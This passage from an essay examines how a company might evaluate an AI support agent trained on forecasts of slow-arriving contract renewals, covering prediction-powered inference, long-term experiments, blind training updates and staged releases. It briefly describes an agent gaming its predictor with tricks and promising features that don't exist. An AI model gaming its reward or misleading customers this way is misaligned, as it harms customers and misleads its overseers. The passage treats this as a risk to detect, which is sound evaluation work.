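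Poor forecasts can even widen the interval. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method that multiplies the forecasts by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For normally distributed data with n known outcomes, even this version improves on using the outcomes alone only if the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is above 1/√(n − 2), which is only 0.03 with 1,000 outcomes but 0.24 with 20.

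Song and colleagues also warn against correcting a predictor with the same outcomes that trained it. The predictor's errors on those outcomes will be unusually small, so the correction will be too weak and the interval too narrow.

The main problem for the support agent is that the method needs a random sample, and the 1,000 matured conversations are the oldest ones, held by an earlier version of the agent. If training has since raised the predictor's overestimate from four points to eight, the true renewal rate is 78%, well outside the interval. The company could pick a random 1,000 conversations from the current month and wait for their outcomes, but after ninety days it would have all 10,000 outcomes and wouldn't need the formula. The method is better suited to outcomes that are expensive to collect, such as an expert's review, than to outcomes that only take a long time to arrive.

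If contracts end on different dates, this problem may be partly avoidable. Some customers will talk to the current agent a week before their contracts end, so their outcomes will arrive almost immediately. These customers may react differently from those with months left, but their outcomes will still come from conversations with the current version.

### How companies evaluate for the long term

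Online platforms have faced this problem for years. Sigerson and colleagues collected the platforms' lessons at a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The organisers drafted propositions beforehand, and the participants discussed and revised them, so the results are an informed consensus rather than a survey of what companies do.

The participants generally preferred simple early measures. They found it hard to beat the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as seven-day activity as a stand-in for six-month activity. Managers want to know why a number moved, and they lose trust in a complicated index that nobody can explain. Simple measures do worse when the outcome is a rare event, like a travel booking, or when a product changes radically.

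Companies check a measure by running a few long experiments and asking whether the measure would have led to the same decisions as the final outcome. Netflix did this in its study of 200 tests. The participants thought an early gain rarely turns into a later loss, except in areas such as pricing and changes to content quality, but they said there is little public, systematic evidence on this.

Sigerson and colleagues don't report how often companies go back and check. They do report that at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. By comparison, platforms with over ten million monthly users each run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and in an earlier survey of 13 organisations most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Long tests are also unrepresentative, because teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large. Few long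 tests therefore show how well a measure predicts big losses.

One participant's example comes close to what reinforcement learning does. Suppose a company's past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could then raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the old relationship with day 60 would no longer hold. An agent trained on a prediction is likely to find tricks like this on its own, so I expect its trainer to need long tests more often than these platforms do.

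### How much training happens blind

Call an update blind if no outcomes have yet arrived from the policy that it produced. Suppose the trainer makes u updates a day, outcomes take D days, and the company refits the predictor to new outcomes every R days. Just after a refit, the policy is uD updates ahead of the newest version with known outcomes. Just before the next refit, the predictor reflects nothing from the last u(D + R) updates. With one update a day, the numbers are as follows:

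| Outcome delay | Time between refits | Blind updates just after a refit | Updates missing from the predictor just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 | 2 |
| 30 days | 7 days | 30 | 37 |
| 90 days | 7 days | 90 | 97 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 90 | 120 |
| 180 days | 30 days | 180 | 210 |

Refitting more often helps very little once the delay is long. With ninety-day outcomes and daily updates, moving from monthly to weekly refits cuts the worst-case lag from 120 updates to 97, and no refit schedule can bring it below 90. With updates every five hours, like Cursor's, the minimum would be about 430.

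The trainer can control the number of updates, however. Suppose earlier releases suggest that forecasts stay within two points of actual renewals for about 60 updates. With monthly refits, the company should then make no more than 60/120 updates a day, or one every two days. (Updates differ in size, so the distance the policy has moved would be a better measure than a simple count.)

Many training runs are shorter than the delay, so they make all their updates before any outcome is observed. A six-week run, for example, ends before its first ninety-day outcome arrives. The practical schedule is to train for 60 updates, stop, and test the result on a random group of customers. At 200 conversations a day for each version, the company would reach 1,450 per version in just over a week and have the last outcomes about 97 days after the test began. It could then refit the predictor and start the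 next run, which allows between three and four runs a year.

### When the check comes after release

If a check after release finds a problem, restoring the old version doesn't bring back the customers who have already left. Drug regulators accept the same risk when they approve a medicine before its confirmatory trial has finished.

The company can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it to few people at first. Suppose the company has 50,000 conversations every ninety days and the new version lowers renewals by four percentage points. A full release would lose 2,000 renewals before the company could see the problem in the outcomes, while a trial with 1,450 conversations would lose 58. But if the new version raised renewals by four points instead, limiting it to the trial would forgo more than 1,900 renewals. A small trial makes most sense after a long blind run, when over-optimisation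 is more likely, or when the potential harm from a bad version exceeds the potential benefit from a good one.

The company can also detect some problems early. If unhappy customers tend to cancel within the first few weeks, it can compare cancellations in the two randomised groups at day 30 and stop the trial if the new version is clearly worse. Before release, it can replay old conversations, as OpenAI does, and count how often the new agent promises features that don't exist. But replaying one reply doesn't show how the customer would have answered it, and the company can only find faults this way that someone has thought to count.

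The second part of the objection is harder to answer. By the time the outcomes arrive, the company may have replaced the version they describe, so they can no longer guide the decision to release it. The company can still use them to judge how far to trust the predictor next time. After several releases, it would have a record of predicted and actual renewals. But the workshop's participants found that such records help only with changes similar to those already recorded, which excludes a policy that has learned a new way to score well with the predictor.
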